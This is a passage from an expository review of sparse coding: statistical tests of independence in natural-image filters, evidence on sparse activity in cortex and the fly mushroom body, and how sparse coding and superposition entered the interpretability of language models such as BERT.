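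### How much redundancy edge filters remove

If independence explains why simple cells respond to edges, edge filters should remove much more redundancy than other filters. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, compared ICA, which produces edge filters, with principal components analysis (PCA), predictive coding and several other ways of removing correlations. The additional reduction in redundancy from ICA was always less than 2%.

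Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) repeated the comparison in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, using images for which other researchers had reported a very large advantage for ICA. They used about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, in grey and in colour. As a baseline, they whitened the patches and then rotated them at random, which gives filters with no regular structure. The table lists reductions in multi-information, in bits per dimension.

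| | Grey | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, compared with pixels | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| Further reduction from PCA | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Further reduction from ICA | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| ICA's further reduction as a share of its total | 2.4% | 3.2% |

ICA's advantage stayed at about 3% for larger patches. Removing correlations therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and filters without orientation can remove them.

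Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall size, as in the shared-scale example. They compared the models by the average number of bits per dimension needed to encode new patches, up to a constant. For grey images, the random filters scored 1.94, ICA 1.85 and the size model 1.65, where lower is better. The size model has two adjustable parameters, while ICA has 1,128 for the rotation and 48 for the shapes of the distributions. Substantial dependence therefore remains after whitening removes the correlations, but linear filters cannot remove most of it.

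They also tested independence by shuffling each ICA coefficient separately across patches. Shuffling preserves each coefficient's distribution but removes any dependence between coefficients, so it would not change their joint statistics if they were already independent. They converted the shuffled coefficients into outputs of the random filters. Each output is a sum of many coefficients, and sums of many independent quantities are close to Gaussian. The outputs were nearly Gaussian for the shuffled data but sharply peaked for the real images, so the real coefficients must depend on one another.

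Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage were larger. Lewicki and Olshausen reported an improvement of 15–20%, but they had first filtered out many of the correlations in the images, which makes the remaining gain look bigger. Another group reported an improvement of more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the colour result with the same data, or find out why, because the earlier procedure was unclear.

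Eichhorn and colleagues found little support for the idea that even a small percentage could matter by capturing what makes an image recognizable. Patches generated by the ICA model looked no more natural than those from the random-filter model. PCA also gave a better trade-off between information and squared reconstruction error, needing up to one bit less per dimension. In *The Independent Components of Natural Images are Perceptually Dependent*, Bethge, Wiecki and Wichmann asked people to predict missing coefficients of image patches. The ICA coefficients showed more perceptual dependence than those of the discrete cosine basis, a set of wave patterns common in image compression.

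These results undermine redundancy reduction by linear filters as an explanation for edge detectors. They bear less directly on the 1996 model, which can be overcomplete and chooses its coefficients through competition. They also leave open whether orientation helps in more complex models, and Eichhorn and colleagues expected that showing a clear advantage for orientation would require nonlinear models.

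### Models that let coefficients depend on one another

Olshausen and Field ended their 1996 paper by asking whether the dependencies that remain in images could explain the properties of neurons at later stages of visual processing. Several groups then built these dependencies into their models.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer's independent subspace analysis (2000) divides the coefficients into groups. Groups are independent of one another, but members of a group need not be. One suitable penalty adds up the sizes of the groups:

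Σ_groups √(Σ_{i in group} aᵢ²)

Two coefficients of 1 add 2 to the penalty if they belong to different groups, but only √2, about 1.41, if they belong to the same group. Coefficients of √2 and 0 in one group add the same amount. The model therefore keeps the number of active groups small without discouraging several members of one group from being active together. When Hyvärinen and Hoyer trained the model on natural images, the filters in each group came to share an orientation and position but differed in where their light and dark stripes fell. A group's overall activity therefore changes little when an edge shifts slightly, like the response of a complex cell in V1. In a related topographic model, the units lie on a grid and the groups are overlapping neighbourhoods, so nearby units come to respond to similar features.

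A model can also use the dependence between features at one stage to learn the features of the next. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, applied ICA to the outputs of simulated complex cells tuned to different stripe widths (spatial frequencies). The new units pooled cells that responded to the same place but preferred different widths. This makes sense because a sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies, so it excites all of those cells at once.

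Pierre Garrigues and Olshausen (2007) gave each coefficient an on/off switch and learned a coupling for each pair of switches. If the switches have values of 0 and 1, a coupling of 1 means that when one switch is on, the odds that the other is on are about 2.7 times higher than when it is off. A negative coupling lowers the odds. When trained on natural images, the model learned both positive and negative couplings between neighbouring basis functions. Garrigues and Olshausen suggested that horizontal connections within V1 might implement these couplings.

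Karklin and Lewicki (2009) modelled covariance, the pattern in which pixels vary together, instead of exact pixel values. Two patches of the same bark can differ at every pixel and still have similar covariance. In their model, each unit adds a learned pattern to the logarithm of the covariance matrix, and some of the units behaved like complex cells. The model still gives these units an independent, sparse prior, so it moves the independence assumption to a higher level.

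The sparse manifold transform of Yubei Chen, Dylan Paiton and Olshausen (2018) uses statistical dependence to identify which dictionary elements are neighbours. When an edge moves in a video, activity passes from one element to others with slightly different positions or orientations. The transform multiplies the sparse coefficients by a matrix chosen to make the result follow as straight a path as possible over time. Elements that represent similar edges end up close together, whereas an independent prior treats them as unrelated.

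In the shared-scale example, *s*, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent, but *a*₁ and *a*₂ are not, because the scale multiplies both. Lighting and surface markings could likewise vary independently and still produce dependent filter outputs. The evidence therefore rules out independent coefficients in a linear model of natural images, but an independent description of another kind may still exist. It would have to allow for multiplication and for objects that hide one another.

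### Recovering a dictionary without independence

Sparse coding can find the right dictionary even when the coefficients are dependent. ICA theory relies on independence to recover the components, which need not be sparse as long as they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can replace independence as the condition for recovering the dictionary.

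In the earlier example of two-pixel patches, the three basis functions light the first pixel, the second pixel, or both equally. If each patch contains only one function, all patches lie on three lines through the origin. A search for three directions that can each explain a patch alone will find these lines, however often each one occurs. The coefficients are strongly dependent, because when one is nonzero the other two are zero.

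The general theorem assumes data of the form *y* = *Aa*, where *A* is the dictionary and *a* has *m* entries, at most *k* of them nonzero. It also requires that no two different *k*-sparse lists of coefficients produce the same data, which is called the spark condition. In the two-pixel case, the condition holds for *k* = 1 because no two functions point along the same line. It fails for *k* = 2 because every patch is a combination of any two of the functions.

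Given this condition and suitable samples, any dictionary of *m* elements that gives a *k*-sparse description of the data must match the original, apart from the order and scale of its elements. The main theorem assumes no probability distribution for the coefficients, but the samples must cover every possible set of *k* active elements. With ten elements and two active at a time, there are 45 sets, and the construction uses 2 × 45² = 4,050 samples. If the non-zero values come from independent random draws, three samples per set are enough, or 135 in total.

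Recovering the elements depends more on whether every set of them occurs in the images than on how often each set occurs. Suppose that two elements always appear together, in varying proportions. Their combinations fill a plane, and any two directions in that plane describe them equally well. A few images containing one element without the other would reveal the right directions, even if the two elements remained strongly dependent. Dorrell and colleagues' theory of efficient codes also depends on which combinations can occur.

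The guarantee is hard to apply in practice. With 192 elements, as in the 1996 experiment, and ten active at a time, even the smaller requirement is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ samples. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with fewer samples than their bounds require, and with some noise. But their theorems assume exact data and do not guarantee that an algorithm will find the answer. Natural images may also have no exactly sparse dictionary to recover.

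A successful dictionary doesn't have to look meaningful. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used a random matrix to compress image patches to half their size before learning a sparse code. The learned dictionary looked random, but correlating its coefficients with the original patches revealed the familiar edge-like functions.

*Complete or Sparse* extends this reasoning to networks trained to classify inputs. In one setting, the labels depend on hidden variables that can have any distribution as long as they are sparse. If the labels depend on a compressed version of these variables that satisfies the spark condition, an ideally trained network preserves enough information to determine each variable. The proof does not assume that the variables are independent. It shows that the sparse solution is unique for a given mapping from variables to activations, but finding that mapping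 from activations alone is harder. In simulations with 16 variables compressed into eight dimensions, a supervised method recovered the variables almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a mean correlation with the true variables of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and did worse with two or three.

The paper's other setting, which predicts neurons that each carry one variable, does assume that the variables are independent within each class. In simulations with five variables, introducing a correlation of 0.5 reduced the match between neurons and variables only slightly, from 0.994 to 0.968. Flipping the signs of a tenth of the values reduced it to 0.770. In this small test, recovering the variables depended much more on their being non-negative than on their being independent.

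### What the 1996 model loses without independence

Bowren remarks that sparse coding assumes independence for convenience, which is a fair description of the assumption's role in learning the dictionary. Learning the dictionary requires a penalty that favours few active coefficients, and the simplest choice is a separate term for each coefficient. Group models don't use these separate terms and still learn edge-like functions.

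Assuming independence harms inference more. If an edge is faint where it crosses one unit, giving a filter response of 0.08, a penalty of 0.1 keeps that unit silent even when the units on either side indicate a strong edge running through it. A prior with couplings could use the neighbours' activity to keep the faint segment. The original model's prior is wrong for natural images, so its coefficients are not the most probable ones.

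The largest loss is the benefit Barlow wanted, the ability to recognize meaningful coincidences. In the shared-scale example, each of the two coefficients has a magnitude above 4 about 9.1% of the time. An animal that assumed they were independent would expect both to be that large in 0.83% of cases, but it happens in 1.66%. The animal would therefore mistake an ordinary effect of contrast for a meaningful coincidence.

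## Whether activity in the cortex is sparse

The 1996 model also assumes that only a few elements are active for any one image. Researchers can compare this assumption with recordings of real neurons, but the results vary widely, partly because studies use different measures of sparseness and record from different cells.

### The Treves–Rolls measure

A common measure, named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, divides the square of a neuron's mean response by the mean of its squared responses:

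a = (Σᵢ rᵢ / n)² / (Σᵢ rᵢ² / n)

Here *r*ᵢ is the neuron's firing rate for stimulus *i*, and *n* is the number of stimuli. A low value means a sparse response. The same formula measures population sparseness if *r*ᵢ is instead the response of neuron *i* to a single stimulus.

| Firing rates for ten stimuli | Squared mean | Mean square | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for one, 0 for the other nine | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
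| 10 for all ten | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 15 for one, 5 for the other nine | 36 | 45 | 0.8 |

If a neuron either fires at a fixed rate or stays silent, *a* is the fraction of stimuli that make it fire. The third cell in the table is just as selective as the first, since one stimulus adds 10 to its firing rate and the others add nothing. But its baseline rate of 5 raises *a* from 0.1 to 0.8. Subtracting the baseline can therefore make a code look much sparser.

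Doubling every firing rate leaves *a* unchanged, so *a* does not measure how many impulses a code uses. There is also no agreed value below which a code counts as sparse. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese remark in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011) that it is not obvious what absolute standard to apply to the cortex.

A useful reference point is 0.5, the value for an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which higher rates become steadily rarer. This distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean rate. A neuron limited to a certain mean rate could therefore reach 0.5 by using its whole range of rates efficiently, without any pressure towards sparseness.

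### Thresholds, silent cells and anaesthesia

Some studies count the neurons whose response exceeds a threshold, such as half of each neuron's highest response. That count depends on how many stimuli the researchers show. Suppose a neuron's responses to images follow an exponential distribution. The highest of 100 responses is typically about five times the mean, and the highest of 2,250 is about eight times the mean. Because the threshold rises with the maximum, the neuron exceeds it for about 8% of the images when researchers show 100, but only about 2% when they show 2,250. The neuron's tuning and its value of *a* (0.5) are the same in both cases.

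The choice of cells also affects the results. Researchers using metal electrodes usually find neurons by detecting their impulses, so they may miss nearly silent ones. Olshausen and Field, who developed the best-known model of V1's simple cells, listed biased sampling among the problems in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). They estimated that researchers had characterized about 40% of V1's neurons, and that standard models explained 30–40% of the variation in those neurons' responses under natural conditions. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of 12–16% explained, so they concluded that about 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained.

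Sparse activity can also have causes unrelated to the neural code. Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, mentions brain state, anaesthesia and variation between trials. With variation between trials, for example, 100 neurons might each respond to an image on a random tenth of its presentations. Only about ten would be active each time, but all 100 would help represent the image. Pietro Berkes, Benjamin White and József Fiser (2009) found that V1 activity in rats was sparser under anaesthesia than when the animals were awake. This makes it harder to interpret studies such as *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, which reports sparse responses in anaesthetized mice.

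### Evidence for sparse activity

In 2000, William Vinje and Jack Gallant recorded V1 neurons in awake macaques while showing them sequences of images that imitated what an animal sees as its eyes move across a natural scene. The images ranged from the size of the neuron's classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can make it fire, to four times that diameter. Their index of sparseness runs from 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every image to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The index rose from about 0.4 for the smallest images to about 0.6 for the larger ones, and the responses of pairs of neurons became less correlated.

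The experiment shows that small stimuli in an empty field can make activity in V1 look less sparse than it is in ordinary vision. However, Vinje and Gallant found that the effect did not depend critically on the structure of the surrounding image, so it may come from general interactions between neighbouring neurons rather than from competition to represent natural images. Zylberberg and colleagues attribute the greater sparseness and lower correlations to inhibitory connections within the cortex.

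Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, tried to avoid the bias towards active cells. They pressed a fine glass pipette against each neuron, which let them isolate its signal even if it rarely fired. They recorded 145 neurons in awake rats, one at a time, while playing tones, sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds. To learn how the whole population responds to a typical sound, they played the same sounds to many neurons instead of searching for the sound that each neuron responded to most strongly.

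At any given moment, fewer than 5% of the neurons increased their firing by more than 20 impulses a second, which amounts to one extra impulse in the 50-millisecond windows the researchers used. Counting any statistically significant increase raised the figure to about 10%. Half of the neurons did not respond detectably to any of the sounds tested. Activity was also very uneven across neurons. Before the sounds began, the median firing rate was 2.8 impulses a second, and about 16% of the neurons produced half of all the impulses. *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (Barth and Poulet) reports the same kind of imbalance across the primary sensory areas.

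Many of the responsive neurons reacted to a wide range of tones, though often only briefly or weakly, so low activity did not mean narrow tuning. The most active neurons had the narrow impulses typical of some inhibitory cells, so they may have been limiting the activity of others. These results are much stronger evidence that few neurons are active at once than that each neuron has one meaning.

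The lowest estimate for V1 comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*. They recorded about a thousand neurons at once in each of two awake macaques, using a microscope and a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, as happens when the cell fires. The monkeys saw 2,250 natural images, each for a second and at least three times. For each image, an average of 6.0 of 1,225 neurons in one monkey and 4.1 of 982 in the other responded at more than half their own maximum, or about 0.5% in each case.

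Tang and colleagues also found that a typical neuron passed this threshold for about 0.5% of the images, and took the agreement as showing that the two kinds of sparseness are comparable. But the two averages have to agree when both calculations use the same threshold, as they do for binary units. In the first monkey, an average of 6.0 neurons responded strongly to each of the 2,250 images, making 13,500 strong responses. Divided among the 1,225 neurons, that is about 11 each, or 0.49% of the images.

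The half-maximum threshold makes part of this sparseness less surprising, since even exponentially distributed responses would give about 2%, but the observed 0.5% is still lower. The recordings may have missed weak firing, because the researchers had confirmed the calcium signal's accuracy only for firing rates between 10 and 150 impulses a second. But they also counted only neurons that responded to at least one image, so including silent ones would lower the percentage further.

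The strongest responses carried a disproportionate amount of the information about the image, but the weaker responses contributed too. A computer program that used all the responses to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey was seeing was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it was still right 28% and 21% of the time. Removing those responses and keeping the other 99.5% also cut the accuracy by about half. To come within 1% of the full accuracy, the program needed the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other.

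### Evidence for denser activity

In 1995, Rolls and Martin Tovee measured the responses of 14 face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys to 23 faces and 45 other natural images. The average value of *a* was 0.65. After they subtracted each neuron's baseline firing, the average was 0.33 for all the images and 0.60 for the faces alone. The neurons were fairly selective for faces over other things but responded to many different faces, which is closer to a distributed code than to one in which only a few specialized neurons are active.

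Karantzas and colleagues described dual-feature neurons, which fire above their baseline for one visual feature and below it for another. They also measured sparseness, using the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses to 1.2 million images. Skewness is high when a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and they called neurons below that value non-sparse. By this measure, 315 of the 443 V1 neurons in their analysis (71%) and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse. There was no natural gap between sparse and non-sparse neurons, and those with higher baseline rates tended to be less sparse.

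These figures are hard to compare with those of Tang and colleagues, who counted strong calcium signals, whereas Karantzas and colleagues measured the shape of predicted firing rates. Tang's group also imaged only the second layer of V1, while Karantzas's group inserted probes through the depth of the cortex. In the rats, the second layer had significantly lower firing rates than the deeper ones. The probes also detect neurons by their impulses, so they probably missed many of the quietest cells. Both results could therefore be accurate for the neurons recorded.

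In 2011, Ben Willmore, James Mazer and Gallant compared macaque V1, V2 and V4 and found that lifetime sparseness did not increase from earlier to later areas. An increase might be expected if evolution or learning had made the cortex as sparse as possible, because neurons in later areas prefer more complex and less common features. The neurons' firing rates were distributed roughly exponentially, as expected if neurons transmit as much information as possible at a limited mean rate. This weakens the case for sparseness as a general goal, although the 1996 model made no prediction about later areas.

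Development is a more direct test, because sparse coding models learn their dictionaries from experience. Berkes and colleagues recorded V1 in ferrets of different ages while the animals watched natural films. Both population and lifetime sparseness decreased with visual experience. They concluded from this, and from the increase in sparseness under anaesthesia, that V1 does not actively maximize sparseness.

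Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) measured how the activity of about 10,000 V1 neurons was spread across dimensions as mice viewed 2,800 natural images. The variance along the *n*th principal component was roughly proportional to 1/*n*. If this held exactly over 2,800 dimensions, the first ten would account for 34% of the variance, the first hundred for 61%, and the remaining 2,700 for the other 39%. They argued that if the variance fell off much more slowly, tiny changes in an image could produce large changes in the neurons' response.

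This rules out an extreme local code in which every image has its own equally active neuron, because such a code would have equal variance in every dimension. But we cannot infer from it how many neurons are active at once, because rotating the axes of the state space leaves the variances unchanged but can turn a sparse code into a dense one.

### What happens when an animal loses sparseness

The most direct evidence that sparseness is useful comes from fruit flies, which have no cortex. Their odour memories depend on Kenyon cells, about 2,000 neurons in a structure called the mushroom body. Only about 5–10% of these cells respond to any one odour, although the neurons that send them input respond much more broadly. In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) found that the APL neuron, a single large neuron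 on each side of the brain, keeps this activity low. Kenyon cells excite the APL neuron, which inhibits them in return.

The researchers bred flies in which a heat-sensitive protein could block the APL neuron's output. By chance, the protein was present in both, one or neither of a fly's two APL neurons, so flies with the same genetic background could serve as controls. Warming the flies to 32 °C blocked output from the neurons that had the protein. More Kenyon cells then responded to many odours, and the responses to different odours became more alike.

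To test memory, the researchers gave flies an electric shock with one odour and measured how much more time they then spent with another. The two odours were either similar (the same two chemicals mixed in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4) or dissimilar (the 4:1 mixture and an unrelated odour). The researchers dissected all 694 flies they tested to see which APL neurons contained the protein. At 32 °C, flies with both neurons blocked were worse than controls at telling the similar odours apart, but just as good with the dissimilar ones. At 21 °C, when the protein had no effect, the two groups performed equally well on both pairs.

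The flies could still learn about dissimilar odours, so the block had not simply damaged memory. It might have affected the Kenyon cells in some other way, and Lin and colleagues note that a definitive test would require activating chosen groups of cells with different degrees of sparseness and overlap. They also argue that sparseness matters only because it makes the responses to different odours less alike. With the dissimilar pair, the response to the odour paired with shock also became less sparse, but it still overlapped little with the response to the other odour, and the flies could tell the two apart.

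A sparser code would not necessarily be better. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of this research, explains that a code with one Kenyon cell for each odour could represent only about 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond. Overlap between responses also helps the fly recognize the same odour despite variation in its neurons' activity, and treat similar mixtures alike, which can be useful.

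### The critique by Spanne and Jörntell

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, object to what they describe as a near-consensus that sparse coding has only benefits. They consider poor generalization its most serious drawback, and they question its value as a measure and the experimental support for it.

They also argue that silent synapses (connections that pass on little or no signal) and inhibitory neurons could provide the main benefits that researchers had credited to sparse coding alone, which are learning speed and memory capacity. For example, if most of a neuron's incoming synapses are silent, the neuron can receive a dense pattern but respond to only a small part of it. New learning would then interfere less with old memories, even though many of the neurons sending signals were active.

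An announcement from Lund University, where both authors worked, quotes Jörntell as saying that findings of a sparse coding mechanism in the brain "are wrong". This is stronger than the paper's summary, which calls the experimental support questionable. The recordings in rats and monkeys do show low activity in some cortical layers and areas. The critique is more convincing against the idea that fast learning and large memories must come from low activity. The fly experiment shows that reducing inhibition can harm discrimination, but inhibition also controls sparseness, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

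Roy describes a theory that the hippocampus uses sparse codes to store individual events after one experience, while the neocortex slowly learns dense codes so that it can generalize. He rejects it because he sees no evidence for dense codes in the brain. Many V1, V4 and face-selective neurons respond broadly, so his claim is hard to maintain unless "dense" means that about half of the neurons are fully active at once.

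### Sparseness as a goal or a by-product

Joel Zylberberg and Michael DeWeese (2013) replied to the ferret study by showing that sparse coding models can become less sparse as they learn. This could happen in an earlier model by Zylberberg and colleagues, in which each unit adjusts its firing threshold to reach a target average rate. If a unit starts out firing less than the target, its threshold falls and it becomes more active, while other learning rules improve its receptive field and reduce its correlations with other units. The finished code can still be sparse, with receptive fields like those of simple cells, so a decrease in sparseness during development doesn't rule out sparse coding. But the reply also makes the theory harder to test, because either an increase or a decrease in sparseness could fit some version of it.

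Limited energy could also explain low activity in the cortex, which makes low activity weaker evidence for sparse coding. Tang and colleagues cite an estimate that the energy needed for impulses allows fewer than 1% of neurons in any brain area to be substantially active at once. They present their figure of 0.5% as consistent with both this limit and sparse coding theory. If it is, we can't tell from the low figure alone which explanation is correct. Willmore and colleagues found higher firing rates than such estimates allow in monkeys performing a demanding task, so the limit may not be strict, though impulses still use energy.

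A better test would compare codes that use the same number of impulses. If ten neurons fire once each, the population value of *a* is 1. If one of them fires ten times and the rest stay silent, it is 0.1. Both patterns use ten impulses, so the energy used by impulses gives no reason to expect one over the other, but selection for sparseness should lead to the second. The strongest evidence would be that, as an awake animal gains visual experience, the same total activity becomes concentrated in fewer neurons without any loss of information about the images. The change should also be greater for natural images than for artificial ones with the same contrast, because a learned dictionary fits the structure of natural images. If sparseness changed only when total firing changed, or changed equally for any image, the need to save energy or general inhibition would be enough to explain it.

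## How sparse coding passed into the study of language models

Engineers can use sparse coding whether or not the cortex does. If a few dictionary elements describe an input well, a program can work with their coefficients instead of the raw input. In the 2000s, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford University applied sparse coding to machine vision and learned dictionaries from images to help programs recognize what new images showed. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites a 2011 work by Ng and colleagues on the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to compute sparse coefficients in a single step. Other researchers applied these methods to words and later to the activations of language models.

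### Word vectors and the first transformers

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, usually calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Similar words have similar vectors, but the individual numbers rarely mean anything to a reader. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues tried to make the numbers meaningful by using a version of sparse coding that allows no negative coefficients.

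They tested the result with a word intrusion task, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". The intruder is easy to spot if the related words all score highly on one dimension of the vectors and that dimension has a clear meaning. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *From superposition to sparse codes* that precision on this task rose from 46.33% for a standard compact method to 92.33% for the sparse one. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, which suggests that sparse coding made the dimensions easier to interpret without adding much information.

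In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to several kinds of word vector. They then showed people groups of words that scored high on the same dimension, each with one intruder added. People found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, and agreement between participants rose from 70% to 77%. Two years later, Subramanian and colleagues got better results with a sparse autoencoder.

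A person's answer in the task depends on the context they infer as well as on the dimension being tested. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this weakness with the list "apple, orange, android", where the intruder is "android" if the list is about fruit and "orange" if it is about operating systems.

Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding to study words with several senses, and suggested that the vector of such a word is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. Their "police lineup" test, which asks people to pick out a word's true senses from a set that includes false ones, favoured the sparse codes. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes their work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that its authors know of. In a later example of such a decomposition, the vector for "apple" is 0.22 of an element for mobile phones and computing, 0.16 of one for fruit,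 and other elements with smaller weights or less clear meanings.

Sparse coding then reached transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer recalculates each word's vector at every layer, using the surrounding text. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Olshausen was a coauthor, and the method was close to his 1996 model. The researchers learned one overcomplete dictionary for all the layers and found the coefficients for each vector by adjusting them repeatedly.

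To interpret a dictionary element, the researchers read the 1,000 word occurrences that activated it most. One element responded to the word "left". At the input layer it did so regardless of the word's sense, but by layer 4 the top examples all involved leaving. A classifier using only this element's coefficient achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5% at identifying when "left" was a verb, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for grammatical labelling. This result concerns a single word, but it shows that one direction in the activations can carry a distinction that BERT draws from context. Other elements responded to strings of adjectives or to measurements followed by a conversion into other units.

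### Neurons with unrelated meanings

Yun and colleagues used a dictionary because BERT's units did not have clear meanings. Interpretability researchers had found the same problem in other networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

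We can't tell from a polysemantic neuron's activity which of its meanings applies, so it is hard to explain a network one neuron at a time.

One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own. The directions can't all be at right angles, but in a space with many dimensions, a very large number can be nearly at right angles. Activating one feature therefore makes the others look slightly active too, which researchers call interference.

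### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. They assumed that features are sparse, that there are more features than neurons, and that some features matter more than others. For sparsity, they cite Olshausen's work on natural images.

Each input *x* is a list of *n* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and tries to recover it:

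h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i*. *W*ᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance *I*ᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network stores only the *m* most important features, much like principal components analysis. Adding the ReLU lets it store more features when they are sparse. In one experiment with five features and two hidden units, the network stored the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

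The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden unit, shows why sparsity helps. The network can store one feature exactly and output the average value of the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With the second method, if only the first feature is active, *h* is positive, the network recovers *x*₁ exactly, and the ReLU sets its estimate of *x*₂ to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active. If *p* = 1 − *S* is the probability that a feature is active, the average loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4 for the first method and *p*²/3 for the second.

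| How often each feature is active | Loss when storing one feature | Loss when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Storing both features is better when each is active less than about 57% of the time. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, lecture notes on the paper, Bau (2024) calls it counterintuitive that sparser features lead to more entangled representations. In this theory, neurons are hard to interpret because features are sparse.

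The calculation also assumes that the two features occur independently, which is the default in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If each is active 10% of the time but they always appear together, the loss for storing both rises from 0.003 to 0.033, and storing only one becomes slightly better. This remains true however rare the features are. If they never appear together, the loss for storing both is zero. Superposition therefore depends on how often features occur together as well as on how rare each one is.

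Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that occur together. These networks tended to represent such features at right angles. With less room, they placed the features close together, and with even less, they stored only the combination (*a* + *b*)/√2. The network then has no separate direction for either feature, so no method could recover them from its activations. Features that rarely occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

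Researchers at organizations including Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results. In another experiment, a network with 40 hidden neurons calculated the absolute values of up to 100 sparse features, so superposition can be useful for computation as well as storage. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this would generalize to real networks, where nobody knows the true features.

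Bau contrasts their account with a 2024 paper in which Park, Choe and Veitch offer another reason why feature directions may not be at right angles. They argue that directions for concepts that can vary freely are at right angles if one measures angles in a way that accounts for how the model's output vectors are distributed. This may explain some of the overlap. But a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, however one measures angles, so any features beyond that number must still overlap.

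Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work showing that this can happen incidentally, because of noise or because training encourages sparse activity. Bricken and colleagues found a more basic reason when they trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had several meanings.

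They explain the result with four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each determine the next word. A single on/off neuron helps predict that word. If it fires only for A, the network can predict the word with certainty a quarter of the time, and otherwise three words are equally likely. The average cross-entropy loss, the standard measure for language models, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two words are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. In this case, making activity as sparse as possible does not give each unit a single meaning.

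### Composition and superposition

Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, later used Thorpe's codes for coloured shapes to distinguish composition from superposition. A code uses composition if it represents properties separately and describes an object by combining them, as the semi-local code does. It uses superposition if it represents more features than it has units, as the highly distributed code does.

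The two strategies compete for the same patterns of activity. Twenty binary units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. If features can occur in any combination, each additional feature doubles the number of patterns needed, so there is room for only 20. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, there is room for more than a million. If up to two can occur together, the limit is 1,447. (These limits come from counting patterns, and do not guarantee that a simple readout could identify the features.)

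Composition lets a network apply what it learns about red things to every red object, while superposition lets it represent more things. Olah argues that a network can't have the full benefit of both, but it can have some of each if only a few features occur at once. Many combinations of features then never occur, so the network can use their patterns for something else. His example is Thorpe's semi-distributed code, which represents colour and shape separately but lets the colours share units.

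Olah also warns against assuming that a network has a feature just because a weighted sum of its units can detect it. In Thorpe's local code, adding up the units for the red triangle, red square and other red objects detects red perfectly, but the code represents its sixteen objects as unrelated and has no component for red.

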